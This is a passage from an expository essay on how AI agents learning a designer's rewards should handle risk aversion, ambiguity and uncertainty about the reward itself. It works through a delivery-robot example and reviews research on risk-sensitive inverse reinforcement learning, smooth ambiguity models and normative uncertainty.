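The learned reward reproduces her choice at even odds because it was learned from that choice. It assigns a value of 150p − 50 to a gamble that gives 100 parcels with probability p and nothing otherwise, while her certainty equivalent for that gamble is 100p² parcels.

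| Chance of 100 parcels | Value under the learned reward | Her certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −35 | 1 |
| 30% | −5 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 62.5 | 56.25 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

At long odds, the robot is far too pessimistic. It would take one sure parcel over a 30% chance of 100, which she values as much as 9 sure parcels. At good odds, it is slightly too willing to gamble. It would take a 75% chance of 100 over a sure 60, but she prefers the sure 60.

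The −50 is consistent with her preferences. Her utilities for 0, 25 and 100 parcels are 0, 5 and 10, and multiplying them by 15 and subtracting 50 gives −50, 25 and 100. The learned reward therefore ranks every gamble over those three amounts as she does. It is wrong for other amounts, such as 1 or 60 parcels, because the learner took those at face value too, while her utility curve gives them different values. A learner that could give every amount its own value and saw enough gambles would recover her square-root utility on some scale. A planner that averages the resulting reward would need no further adjustment.

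Suppose an engineer has heard that the designer is risk-averse and adds a planner that judges each option by the worse half of its cases. The worse half of G is an empty van, so G scores −50, and the robot chooses a sure 16 parcels instead. It would choose even a single sure parcel over G. The designer prefers G to a sure 16, and a planner that averaged the same learned reward would also choose G, since it values G at 25. The −50 already reflects her risk aversion, so the engineer's planner counts it twice.

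The method of Ellis and colleagues could make this mistake. It interprets demonstrations as if drivers cared only about average reward, then uses the lowest possible weight for any terrain whose weight is still uncertain. If the drivers avoided mud because it occasionally traps a vehicle, that aversion to risk would already have lowered the likely weights for mud, and choosing the lowest of them would lower mud's weight further.

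### An experiment with simulated users

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu et al., 2026) tests whether a learner does better when its model of the user allows for risk aversion. The test uses a robot that moves among pedestrians. People who teach such robots often compare two fixed trajectories, but in the real world each action can have many outcomes, and the worst, a collision, is rare.

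The experiment was a two-dimensional simulation of corridors, intersections, doorways and open spaces, in which a standard model of crowd movement controlled the pedestrians. The robot had seven actions, such as slowing down, stopping or turning left. For each scene and action, Tung and colleagues simulated 50 rollouts, or random continuations, and summarised each by five features: the closest distance to a pedestrian, how far the robot made people deviate, its progress towards the goal, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions. The true reward was a weighted sum of these features, with weights of 0.10, −0.20, 0.30, 0.05 and −0.25.

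Synthetic users then compared pairs of actions. One kind averaged the reward over the 50 rollouts. The others followed cumulative prospect theory, a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory, in which losses also count for more than gains. These users had one of two risk profiles. The first used parameters that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated from experiments, including a factor of 2.25 on losses. The second was more extreme, with a factor of 3.

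Because of the probability weights, a risk-neutral learner cannot match the user's choices with a single collision penalty. Under the stronger profile, she treats a chance p of the worst outcome as exp(−√(−ln p)). If a collision happens in one rollout out of 50, she treats its probability as about 14%, roughly seven times the true figure. Leaving aside the curve on the outcomes themselves, the learner would need a penalty seven times too large to match her choices. If the collision happens in half the rollouts, she treats its probability as about 43%, and the learner would need a penalty slightly smaller than the true one. The −50 penalty had the same problem, since it fitted G but failed at other odds.

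Tung and colleagues trained two learners on the comparisons, one that assumed users average the reward and one that estimated the reward weights together with the user's prospect-theory parameters. They scored each learner by its regret on new scenes, which is how much worse its chosen action was than the true user model's choice. They repeated every test with five random seeds.

| Synthetic user | Learner that assumes averaging | Learner that also fits risk parameters |
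|---|---|---|
| Averages the reward | Lowest regret | Higher regret, because the extra parameters need more data |
| Prospect theory, estimated parameters | Regret stays higher | Regret falls steadily with more comparisons |
| Prospect theory, stronger parameters | Regret stays higher | Regret falls steadily with more comparisons |

Each learner did best when its assumption matched the user. That is encouraging, but the test was easy for the matched learners because the users chose by exactly the formula the learner was fitting. Tung and colleagues used no human subjects and call the results preliminary. They suggest that the averaging learner fits risk-averse users by distorting the reward, and the collision arithmetic makes this plausible. But regret measures the quality of choices, not the accuracy of the recovered weights, so low regret alone can't show that a learner has correctly separated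 what a user values from how she treats risk.

### Reading risk attitudes from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from her behaviour, and most of its methods assume that she maximises an average. In 2017 several researchers dropped that assumption. Ratliff and Mazumdar's *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) fits a curve from prospect theory, in which a gain of x above a reference point is worth k·x^ζ and losses have their own k and ζ. Powers below 1 make a person risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses, which is the usual pattern in experiments. Their algorithm adjusts the parameters by gradient steps until the model's behaviour matches the observed behaviour. They tested it on a grid world and on a model of passengers responding to changing fares, which used prices and travel times from a ride-sharing company.

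In the same year, Anirudha Majumdar and co-authors inferred risk attitudes without choosing a formula in advance. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) extended that work in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*. They model a person as judging each action by its average cost under the worst distribution in a set of probability distributions. She is risk-neutral if the set contains only the true probabilities, and she considers only the worst case if it contains every distribution. The learner starts with every distribution and, after each observed action, removes some that are incompatible with that action being her best choice. In a simulated control problem, the remaining set closely matched the true one after about 20 observations.

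They also had ten people in a realistic driving simulator follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car held its course, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. They trained the model on one minute of driving and tested it on another. Some participants stayed close behind, while one stayed about six car lengths back on average. For that driver, the risk-sensitive model predicted behaviour about 22% better than a model that averaged costs. The inferred set gave high probabilities to the leader braking.

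Singh and colleagues assume that adding a sure amount to every outcome of a gamble changes its value by exactly that amount, so their model only suits designers who treat a gamble the same way however much they already have. The designer who weights p as p² fits this model, but the square-root designer doesn't, because her choice at the depot depends on the running total.

Lazzati and Metelli's model suits the square-root designer. They expect most people with no money to choose a sure €50 over a gamble between €150 and nothing, but to take the gamble if they have €1,000. To check, they asked 15 lab members what they would do in a five-step task with money at stake, for every combination of situation, step and running total. Ten of the 15 gave answers that changed with the running total. The survey was small, informal and about imagined choices, but its result conflicts with the assumption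 in most earlier methods that behaviour ignores the past. A learner that makes this assumption would see the delivery designer sometimes choose the sure 36 at the depot and sometimes G, and might conclude that she is nearly indifferent between them. If it recorded the running total, it could treat each visit to the depot as a different gamble and learn something new about her utility curve.

### How many gambles it takes

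Lazzati and Metelli assume that the learner knows the reward and has to learn only the utility function. Even then, behaviour in one environment usually fits many utility functions. Suppose the delivery designer chooses a sure 36 over G and G over a sure 16, and her utility has the form x^(1−ρ), where a higher ρ means more risk aversion. Her first choice implies that ρ is above about 0.32, and her second that it is below about 0.62. Values of 0.35 and 0.6 both fit, but a designer with ρ = 0.35 would choose G over a sure 30, while one with ρ = 0.6 would choose the 30.

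They prove that, in some tasks, two utility functions can explain all the observed behaviour yet have no best plan in common after a change in either the probabilities or the rewards. Even in the original task, adopting one of the candidates doesn't guarantee good results, because a plan that is almost perfect under one can be much worse under the other. But they also prove that the utility function is unique if the learner knows all the best deterministic plans in every possible environment with at least three states, two actions and two steps.

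No one will ever have that much data, but the proof suggests the right kind of question to ask. An interviewer can vary the sure amount until the designer is indifferent between it and the gamble G. If she starts with the range from 0 to 100 parcels and halves it with each question, seven answers locate the certainty equivalent of G to within a parcel. Repeating this with another gamble gives another point on the curve.

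Small gambles are a poor guide to large ones. Suppose that, with 50 parcels delivered, the designer refuses an even chance of 10 fewer or 11 more. Both a square-root utility and the exponential utility 1 − e^(−0.01x) predict this refusal. With 300 delivered, the square-root designer would accept an even chance of 100 fewer or 125 more, but the exponential designer would refuse it even if the possible gain were a million. Singh and colleagues cite Matthew Rabin's theorem that slight risk aversion over moderate stakes can imply an absurd degree of it over large ones. A robot that has learned a utility curve from small gambles should therefore not rely on it for large ones.

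*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) describes a person by a cost for each outcome and a rule for reweighting probabilities. Given a finite list of candidate descriptions that includes the true one, the paper shows that for any two candidates, there is an environment in which they would act differently. Random questions eventually identify the right candidate, and in simulations, questions chosen to separate the remaining candidates did so much faster.

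For example, such a question can distinguish the square-root designer from the one who weights p as p², even though they answered the interview identically. The first considers an even chance of 100 or 25 parcels as good as a sure 56.25, and the second considers it as good as a sure 43.75. Given a choice between this gamble and a sure 50, the first would take the gamble and the second would take the 50. Cheng and colleagues also extend the method to people who discount the future at an unknown rate. If no one on the list matches the person exactly, the method can at best find a close match.

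When the learner doesn't know what the designer values either, it may be unable to tell her values from her risk aversion. If she refuses to send 100 crates over the unreliable bridge, she may dislike the gamble, or crates may be worth little to her. The learner can find out what crates are worth to her by asking her to compare them with parcels on an open road, and then infer her risk aversion from her choices about the bridge. Singh and colleagues also tried to recover costs and risk attitude together. Their learner finds the products of cost weights and probabilities, but the weights and probabilities can be separated cleanly only if those products have the right structure, which the method doesn't guarantee.

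All of this assumes that her answers are reliable. Clatterbuck and colleagues review the ways researchers elicit risk attitudes, such as asking people to choose between a gamble and each of a list of sure amounts, or between random pairs of lotteries. They find that different methods give inconsistent results and that hypothetical choices don't predict real ones. A curve fitted to the designer's interview answers may therefore have the wrong shape, even if it fits all of them.

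### Telling dislike of ambiguity from dislike of risk

The drivers in Singh and colleagues' experiment knew which manoeuvres the leading car might make, but not how likely each was. The cautious driver may have disliked gambling on the leader's next move, disliked not knowing the odds, or believed that braking was common. Singh and colleagues count it as an advantage that their model covers both risk aversion and ambiguity aversion, but this is a limitation for a robot that must distinguish caution about outcomes from caution about other doubts.

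*Identification of smooth ambiguity* (Polemarchakis, Selden and Song, 2025) gives conditions under which an investor's choices separate her attitude to risk when the odds are known from her attitude to doubt about the odds. It uses the model of Klibanoff and colleagues, which describes the first with a curve u and the second with a curve v. The investor divides her money between consuming now and buying assets that pay later. Observers see what she would buy at every price and have to recover u, v and her probabilities from this.

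The main requirement is a risky asset whose payoffs have the same distribution whichever odds are right, which Polemarchakis and colleagues call ambiguity-free. If the investor holds only that asset and a completely safe one, the mix depends only on her risk aversion, so observers can infer her utility function u from it. They can then infer her probabilities from her purchases of assets whose odds she doubts, as long as the value she gets from an extra unit varies differently under each of the possible odds. Observers don't need to know exactly which odds she considers, only a list that includes them, and they can test the list by checking whether the fitted preferences predict her purchases.

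In the delivery example, G is the ambiguity-free asset, since the bridge is open half the time whether or not crates count. Cargo N is the ambiguous one. Observers can therefore learn from G how someone treats outcome risk, but not what probability she gives to crates counting. In a similar example from Polemarchakis and colleagues, observers who know both curves still can't recover an investor's probabilities when her only risky asset has the same expected utility under each of the possible odds.

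In their proofs for this version of the model, Polemarchakis and colleagues recover v from choices between safe consumption now and safe consumption later. In another version they recover u that way, and then need an asset whose average payoff and average squared payoff are the same under all but one of the possible odds. These saving choices involve no gamble, so they reveal an attitude to gambles only because the model assumes that one curve governs both timing and risk, or both timing and ambiguity. By this method, a designer who only wants parcels spread evenly over the week would look risk-averse. The paper's more general version, which separates all three attitudes, requires both kinds of asset.

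The designer can't supply the ambiguous choices, because she knows whether crates count, but someone who shares the robot's doubt could. Suppose a depot manager has to load the van knowing that the designer wants either crates or drums, but not both, and not knowing which. He values parcels as she does, and he considers a sure load of 100 crates only as good as 6.25 parcels. He may be pessimistic, since a square-root φ and even odds give this answer. Or he may have no pessimism and think that crates count with probability 25%, because ¼ × 10 = 2.5, the utility of 6.25 parcels.

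Asking the manager about drums can distinguish the two explanations. If he thinks the odds are even and is pessimistic, drums are worth 6.25 parcels to him as well, but if he only doubts the crates, drums have an average utility of 7.5 and are worth 56.25 parcels. An engineer who measures someone's caution with only one kind of unfamiliar cargo can't distinguish caution from a low opinion of that cargo. Whether the robot should copy the attitude of the manager, the designer or a user is a separate question.

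### When her degree of risk aversion stays in doubt

A robot may have to act before anyone has asked the designer about gambles. Suppose it has only seen her rank sure deliveries, and it thinks her utility is x^(1−ρ), with ρ equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 0.75. The certainty equivalent of G is then 50, 25 or 6.25 parcels, respectively, while a sure 16 parcels is worth 16 in all three cases. If the robot is pessimistic and compares the worst cases in parcels, it delivers the sure 16, because 16 is more than 6.25.

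Another engineer prefers to rescale each utility function so that it runs from 0 for no parcels to 1 for 100. This doesn't change which option is better under any one hypothesis. G now scores 0.5 under all three hypotheses, since it is an even chance of the best or worst result on the scale. The sure 16 scores 0.16, 0.40 or 0.63, depending on the hypothesis. Its worst case is below G's 0.5, so the same pessimistic rule sends the robot to the bridge.

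The two engineers agree about every hypothesis and its probability, but they hold different things fixed when they compare hypotheses. Measuring in parcels makes a sure load worth the same under every hypothesis, so only gambles can look worse than expected, and they look worst if the designer is very risk-averse. The scale from 0 to 1 fixes the value of an empty van and of a full one, and therefore of every gamble between them. Only the sure loads in between then have uncertain values, and 16 parcels look worst if she is risk-neutral, because they are then worth only 0.16. On either scale, the worst-case rule favours the options whose value is the same under every hypothesis.

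Changing the top of the second scale is enough to show this. If the engineer sets every utility to 0 at no parcels and 1 at 16 parcels, the sure 16 scores 1 under all three hypotheses, while G scores 3.13, 1.25 or 0.79. Choosing by the worst case again gives the 16 parcels. The engineer can't learn which scale is right from the designer's choices, because they show only how she compares options under her own utility function. They don't show whether G for a very risk-averse designer is better or worse than 16 parcels for a risk-neutral one. The zero point of each hypothesis raises the same difficulty, although here all three zeros agree and the problem is in the units.

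Averaging over the hypotheses also depends on the scale, but much less if the scale is sensible. The table shows the largest sure load for which the robot would still choose G under each rule. It includes the raw values of x^(1−ρ), which an engineer might use without thinking about scale.

| Scale | G under ρ = 0, 0.5, 0.75 | Sure 16 under ρ = 0, 0.5, 0.75 | Worst case takes G over sure loads below | Average takes G over sure loads below |
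|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent in parcels | 50, 25, 6.25 | 16, 16, 16 | 6.25 parcels | 27.1 parcels |
| 0 for no parcels, 1 for 100 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.16, 0.40, 0.63 | 50 parcels | 26.6 parcels |
| Raw x^(1−ρ) | 50, 5, 1.58 | 16, 4, 2 | 6.25 parcels | 47.1 parcels |

All three hypotheses prefer G if the sure load is below 6.25 parcels, and all three prefer the sure load if it is above 50. Between those figures they disagree, and the choice of scale alone decides what a worst-case robot does, because changing the scale moves its switching point from one end of the range to the other. Averages on the first two scales disagree only about loads near 27 parcels. On the raw scale, rewards run up to 100 under the risk-neutral hypothesis but only to about 3.2 under the most risk-averse one, so the risk-neutral hypothesis dominates the average.

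Lazzati and Metelli also fix the ends of their utility scale. This is legitimate when the aim is to find one person's utility function, but it causes problems when a planner compares the values given by several candidate functions.

A robot that assumes, when in doubt, that its designer strongly dislikes gambles will make the pooled planner's mistakes if she turns out to have a square-root utility. Under the most risk-averse hypothesis, she values x parcels at the fourth root of x, which is the pooled planner's curve. Someone might still defend the parcel scale by appealing to this assumption, since it gives the robot a clear policy.

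An engineer could also compare mistakes instead of values. If the robot takes the sure 16 and the designer is risk-neutral, it gives up 34 parcels, or 0.34 on the scale from 0 to 1. If it takes G and she is very risk-averse, it gives up 9.75 parcels, or 0.13. Taking the 16 is the worse mistake on both scales, so a rule that minimises the largest possible mistake chooses G. Each mistake is a difference between two values, so it doesn't depend on where a hypothesis puts its zero, but it does depend on the units. On the raw scale, this rule would put the switching point near 48 parcels instead of about 28.

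The robot can settle this doubt by asking the designer what sure load she considers exactly as good as G. An answer near 50, 25 or 6.25 identifies one of the three hypotheses, and an answer such as 12 shows that all three are wrong.

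## Whether doubt about the reward deserves caution of its own

The delivery robot often has to load its van before the designer can answer a question, so cargo N has to be valued while it is still unclear whether its 100 crates count as parcels or for nothing. The designer values x parcels at √x. If the two possibilities are equally likely, averaging her values makes N worth 25 parcels, the same as route G. Applying a square-root outer function φ to those values before averaging lowers this to 6.25 parcels. Since √x already accounts for her dislike of gambles, the lower figure needs a separate justification.

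### The case for plain averaging

Let pᵢ be the probability of hypothesis i, q(x) the probability that a plan leads to outcome x, and uᵢ(x) the utility of that outcome under the hypothesis. If the hypotheses share a scale, the plan's average utility is

Σᵢ Σₓ pᵢ q(x) uᵢ(x).

The plan is then a lottery over pairs of an outcome and a hypothesis, and the sum is the same whether the uncertainty about the pair comes from chance or ignorance. Every uᵢ is already curved to reflect the designer's risk aversion, so the sum penalizes N's uncertainty at the same rate as G's.

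Extra pessimism can lower designers' average utility, as an example with 100 depots shows. Each depot has its own designer and robot. Every robot correctly gives even odds that its designer counts crates, so 50 of the designers do. Each robot can deliver either N or 9 parcels for certain. Robots with the square-root φ treat N as 6.25 parcels, so they deliver the 9, which gives every designer a utility of 3. Robots that average over the possible rewards deliver N, which gives half of the designers 10 and the other half 0, for an average of 5. A designer choosing a kind of robot before learning which depot was hers would choose the robots that average, since she prefers an even chance of 10 or 0 to a sure 3 when the outcome depends on a bridge.

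Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, point out that uncertainty about value has the same form as an older thought experiment where a person chooses how to arrange a society without knowing who in it she will be. The economist John Harsanyi argued that she should maximise expected utility, and the philosopher John Rawls that she should make the worst position as good as possible. In the depot example, Rawls's rule means delivering the 9 parcels. My hundred designers would side with Harsanyi, but only because the robots' odds are right and the designers' utilities share a scale.

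### What the average is an average of

Dietrich and Jabarian don't defend averaging. They ask what it means once options contain chance as well as doubt about value, and they find four versions, which can disagree. In the terms of the delivery example, the versions are these:

- Standard: value the whole option, with its chances, under each hypothesis, then average over the hypotheses.
- Ex-post: value each definite outcome under each hypothesis, then average over all the pairs.
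- Ex-ante: work out how likely the option is to end at each level of value, whatever the source of the uncertainty. Value that gamble over levels under each hypothesis, then average.
- Reverse: for each outcome separately, work out which levels of value the doubt about the hypothesis leaves open. Value that gamble under each hypothesis, then average over hypotheses and outcomes.

Their example has two equally likely hypotheses about the true reward. Under both, an even chance of value 4 or value 0 is worth only 1, below its average of 2. The first option leads with certainty to an outcome worth 4 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other. The second leads by chance either to an outcome worth 4 under both hypotheses or to one worth 0 under both.

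| Option | Standard | Ex-post | Ex-ante | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only reward uncertainty | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only outcome risk | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The standard version values the uncertain reward at 2, the plain average of 4 and 0, but values the chancy option at 1, its value under each hypothesis. The ex-post version evaluates only definite outcomes, so it never deducts anything. The ex-ante version treats both options as the same even chance of 4 or 0 and values both at 1. The reverse version deducts only for doubt about which hypothesis is true.

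The risk in this example is about value rather than a quantity such as parcels. If √x measures how much x parcels matter to the delivery designer, G has value 10 or 0, and she treats it as worth exactly the average, 5, so she has no aversion to risk about value.

The second delivery designer does. She values every parcel equally but weights a chance p as p², so an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth 25 to her, not 50. If both hypotheses about crates describe a designer like her, the four versions give these values:

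| Option | Standard | Ex-post | Ex-ante | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route G | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Cargo N | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 crates over the unreliable bridge | 12.5 | 25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |

For the square-root designer, all four versions give 5 for G, 5 for N and 2.5 for the crates on the bridge. Dietrich and Jabarian prove that the versions agree on every option exactly when, under every hypothesis with positive probability, each gamble's value is the average value of its outcomes. One direction has a short proof. If gambles are worth their averages, each version groups the pairs of outcome and hypothesis in some way, averages within each group, and then averages the results, weighted by the groups' probabilities. This gives the overall average however the pairs are grouped.

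For the other direction, suppose a hypothesis with probability p values a gamble at v, while the gamble's outcomes average m. Take two versions that differ only under that hypothesis, where the first values the gamble as a whole and the second values its outcomes separately. The first version's value minus the second's is p(v − m). For G and the second designer, each of the two hypotheses contributes ½ × (25 − 50) = −12.5, and together they make up the gap between 25 and 50 in the table.

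Ranking gambles by expected utility isn't quite enough for the four versions to agree. Someone might value every parcel equally but rank gambles by the average of √x. She would make the same choices as the square-root designer, but on her scale of value G would be worth 25 rather than its average of 50. Harsanyi and Amartya Sen long disputed whether von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility measures value itself. Sen denied that it must, and Dietrich and Jabarian side with him. An engineer can avoid the dispute by writing each hypothesis directly as a utility function whose average ranks gambles. If those functions share a scale, the four versions become the same, and N is worth 25 parcels.

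### Caution the robot can take from the designer

If the robot is sure that its designer dislikes uncertain value, it has a reason to dislike it on her behalf, whatever the source of the uncertainty. Dietrich and Jabarian call this principle risk-impartiality. They don't defend it, and they leave open what it requires when the hypotheses disagree about risk. In their example, only the ex-ante version satisfies it for both kinds of uncertainty. The standard version, which they say the philosophical literature has taken for granted, applies her risk aversion to uncertainty about the bridge but not to uncertainty about the crates.

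For the second designer, deference lowers N from 50 to 25. It applies her own rule once, to a number that contained no deduction, so nothing is counted twice. The same is true for the person who values each parcel equally but ranks gambles by √x. A robot that averages her value numbers makes the same mistake as one that averages certainty equivalents in parcels. It can avoid this by averaging √x instead.

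Deference therefore only brings N level with G. Reaching 6.25 parcels also requires the judgment that uncertainty about what the designer wants is worse than uncertainty about the bridge.

Although the designer knows whether crates count, she faces a gamble when she builds the robot, because she doesn't yet know which unfamiliar goods it will meet. Some will matter to her and some won't, and the robot will have to guess which. Her attitude to gambles is therefore relevant to how it should guess.

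### Reasons for a further penalty

The most common reason for extra pessimism is that the posterior may be wrong. The square-root φ is a strange remedy for this. For a load worth either 10 or nothing, it gives 10p², which has the same effect as squaring the robot's probability p that the load is worth 10. In an overconfident robot's record, for example, goods given a 10% chance of counting might have counted 30% of the time, and goods given a 90% chance might have counted 70% of the time.

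| Robot's probability | Value after correcting the odds | Value with the square-root φ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 parcels | 0.01 parcels |
| 90% | 49 parcels | 65.6 parcels |

The correction moves both probabilities towards the middle, while φ lowers both. It does so far too much for the doubtful goods and too little for the goods the robot is confident about, which make up most of what it will load. An engineer with such a record should correct the odds instead of using φ.

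Without a record, pessimism is easier to defend, because a planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated. This fits the earlier grid experiments, where planning for the worst tenth helped most when the posterior was badly overconfident. The penalty should then match how far chosen plans have fallen short of their estimates, and it should shrink as the estimates improve.

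The robot's prior can account for the danger of lava, even though lava looks like a stronger case for separate caution. Designers usually arrange the familiar parts of a task to suit them, and an unfamiliar thing they never mentioned is more likely to do serious harm than equally great good. A robot that thinks lava is as likely to be good as bad has misjudged the probabilities. With a prior that reflects the greater chance of harm, it can keep averaging over the possible rewards.

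Doubt about the scale gives more reason to distrust a pessimistic φ than to distrust the average, although it is sometimes offered as another reason for caution. Dietrich and Jabarian call the assumption that values are comparable across hypotheses strong and debatable. They also note that the standard version needs only a shared unit, so that differences in value are comparable, and not a shared level. A pessimistic φ needs both, as we saw in the example of the river road and the hill road.

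They add that comparisons are easier to justify among theories of a similar type, such as ones that differ only in how averse they are to inequality. That may be true, but the three candidates for the designer's degree of risk aversion differed in a single number, and the choice of scale still determined what a pessimistic robot chose. A veto rule suits an engineer who completely distrusts the scale. Under this rule, the robot departs from a default only if every hypothesis favours the change. N is better than the sure 36 under one hypothesis and worse under the other, so the robot delivers whichever of the two is the default. The engineer has no degree of caution to set, but has to justify the choice of default.

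The argument for caution is partly right, because losses that can't be undone do need more care. Once the van has left with the wrong load, the robot can't redo the trip. If the robot can ask about the crates before it leaves, it will take N when they count and the sure 36 when they don't, for an average utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. That equals the utility of a sure 64 parcels, compared with 36 for leaving at once with the better of the two loads. A robot that averages would wait even if the delay meant losing up to about 43% of whatever it then loaded.

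So even without φ, the robot has a strong reason to wait. If no answer will ever come, waiting gains nothing and N is worth 25 parcels again. The square-root φ deducts the same amount from N whether or not an answer is coming. A fixed penalty can stand in for the value of waiting when a planner looks only one trip ahead, but it should roughly equal the value of the information and fall to zero when there is nothing more to learn.

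Averaging also accounts for permanent losses that are very large. If the crates have a 5% chance of contaminating the depot, at a utility of −200, and a 95% chance of counting, at a utility of 10, their average utility is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5, so the robot leaves them behind.

The remaining reason is the designer's own fear of being misread. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two views of why risk attitudes matter. On the instrumental view, risk attitudes are strategies for getting what a person values. On the intrinsic view, the person minds the risk-taking itself. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a cautious saver whose financial adviser secretly makes a reckless bet with her retirement money and wins. She has lost nothing on the instrumental view, but on the intrinsic view the adviser has done something she disvalued, even though she is richer.

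A designer could feel this way about a robot that acts on guesses about her wishes, including guesses that turn out right. Then φ describes something she wants, and an interviewer can measure it by asking what sure load would be as good as letting the robot act on an even guess between 100 parcels' worth and nothing. If she says 25, she treats guesses like the bridge and φ should be a straight line. If she says 16, φ(U) = U^0.76 reproduces her answer, and the square root is too severe. As with the depot manager and his drums, the interviewer should also ask about the opposite guess. If she has already put a penalty for guessing into the reward, a curved φ would penalize guessing twice.

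### Whether a measured attitude can travel

An engineer who measures φ in an interview will want to reuse it for a different van with different cargo. This is legitimate only if φ describes a person's attitude and the posterior describes what she knows. Klibanoff and colleagues claimed that the model behind the two-layer formula separates the two. Epstein (2010) argues in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* that it does not.

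He starts with Ellsberg's urn, which holds one red ball and two others that are blue or green in unknown proportion. He then adds a second urn to explain where the proportion comes from. This urn also holds three balls, one labelled r and two labelled b or g in unknown proportion. A draw from it determines the contents of the first urn. Label r gives one ball of each colour, b gives one red and two blue, and g gives one red and two green.

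People can now bet on the colour or on the label. Epstein thinks that someone who prefers to bet on red over blue because she doesn't know the mixture should also prefer to bet on r over b. She knows even less about the labels, since the construction guarantees at least a 1/9 chance of blue but no minimum chance of b. But in the model she maximises an ordinary average when she bets on which mixture is right, and a bet on the label is such a bet here. So she can't show Ellsberg's pattern on the labels, even though it ought to be stronger there.

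Epstein's second version bears more directly on φ. The label urn now has 90 balls, 30 of them r. In one scenario the person knows only that the other 60 are b or g, and in another she also knows that there are at least 20 of each. It seems natural that b and g are equally good bets in each scenario, that a bet on r is worth the same in both, and that a bet on b is worth more in the second, because she knows more. If φ stays fixed, the equal value of r means she gives r the same probability in both scenarios. She splits the rest equally between b and g, so her beliefs are the same in both too, and the model can't explain why the bet on b improved. Epstein concludes that φ would have to change, although only her information differs. Economists had been setting φ from urn choices and using it to explain asset prices, and he sees no justification for that.

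Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that his description of the situation leaves out a fact the person is unsure about, the number of b balls in the label urn. They use six balls, two of them r, so the number of b balls is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each number determines the odds for every label and colour, and φ applies across the five possibilities. If k balls carry the label b, the chance of b is k/6 and the chance of blue is (1 + k)/9. Learning that there is at least one b and one g rules out two of the five possibilities.

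With equal probabilities for the cases still open and a square-root φ, each bet is as good as the following known chance of winning:

| Bet | Number of b balls unknown | At least one b and one g |
|---|---|---|
| Red, or label r | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Blue | 31.2% | 32.7% |
| Label b | 25.2% | 31.8% |

Every ranking that Epstein asked for appears, including the stronger dislike of the label bets. Both columns use the same φ and differ only in beliefs.

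He had anticipated this answer, objecting that one could design another experiment for the enlarged description, then another for the next, and that the model's assumption about bets on mixtures would become impossible to check. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the description has to include whatever the decision-maker's information is about, a rule that doesn't depend on how the experiment turns out. Bets on two physical urns also remain testable. Their reply seems right about these examples, but it makes the separation depend on how well the modeller lists what a person is unsure of.

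For the delivery robot, that list changes how much N is worth. Suppose one engineer writes two equally likely hypotheses, one in which crates count and one in which they don't. The square-root φ then values N at 6.25 parcels. A second engineer has watched the designer judge many kinds of unfamiliar goods, about half of which counted. He treats the crates as one draw at known odds, so N has an expected utility of 5 and is worth 25 parcels. A third thinks the share of unfamiliar goods that count is equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 90%. He applies φ to expected utilities of 1, 5 and 9 and values N at about 18.7 parcels. All three give crates a 50% chance of counting and use the same φ. An engineer who copies a φ from one robot to another should check that both robots divide uncertainty in the same way between separate hypotheses and known odds within a hypothesis.

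### Proxies for one person and proxies for many

So far, the designer's attitude to risk has stood in for everyone's. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks on whose behalf a machine takes risks. She treats artificial agents as moral proxies, extensions of the people they act for. Those people may be what she calls low-level agents, such as the user of a car or the person whose job the machine does, or high-level agents, such as the designers and regulators who control thousands of machines at once.

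In Thoma's main example, a rescue centre can send its team to one accident and save one person for certain, or to another with a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Every life counts equally, so the risk is about value itself. Thoma thinks many human coordinators would save the one person, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. She finds this even more plausible when the chance of saving three is 34%, although the expected number saved is still slightly above one.

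If a designer fixes 100 such decisions at once, the safe policy saves 100 people and the risky one saves 150 on average. If the accidents are independent, the chance that the risky policy saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. In her second case, a car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Over 100,000 independent repetitions, staying kills 300 people on average and changing kills 200. A high-level agent who always made the cautious choice to stay would almost certainly cause more deaths.

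Thoma's argument for neutrality works for chance because chance averages out, but it works much less well for doubt about the reward. For example, a designer might own 100 vans and value the total delivered at its square root. Each van could carry 36 parcels for certain, each could take G over a separate bridge, or all could carry crates, with the robots sharing a single doubt about the reward for crates.

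| What all 100 vans do | Total delivered that counts | Average utility | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 36 each | 3,600 | 60 | 3,600 parcels |
| Route G, separate bridges | About 5,000 | About 70.6 | About 4,990 parcels |
| Cargo N | 10,000 or 0 | 50 | 2,500 parcels |

With one van, she preferred the sure 36 to G. With 100, she prefers G, since the bridge trips will almost certainly deliver more than 3,600 in total, and she ranks N last. The possibility of a year of wasted trips is a good reason to be warier of the crates than of a bridge, and her curve accounts for it without φ, provided the curve is applied to the total.

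If the 100 vans serve 100 customers whose wishes are independent, the company's total averages out even for crates, but each customer's own delivery is still a gamble. For a customer who dislikes gambles, someone else's good delivery doesn't make up for that risk. Thoma stresses that this isn't a coordination problem in which everyone would gain from a common rule. The risk-averse customer wants a different choice made in her own case.

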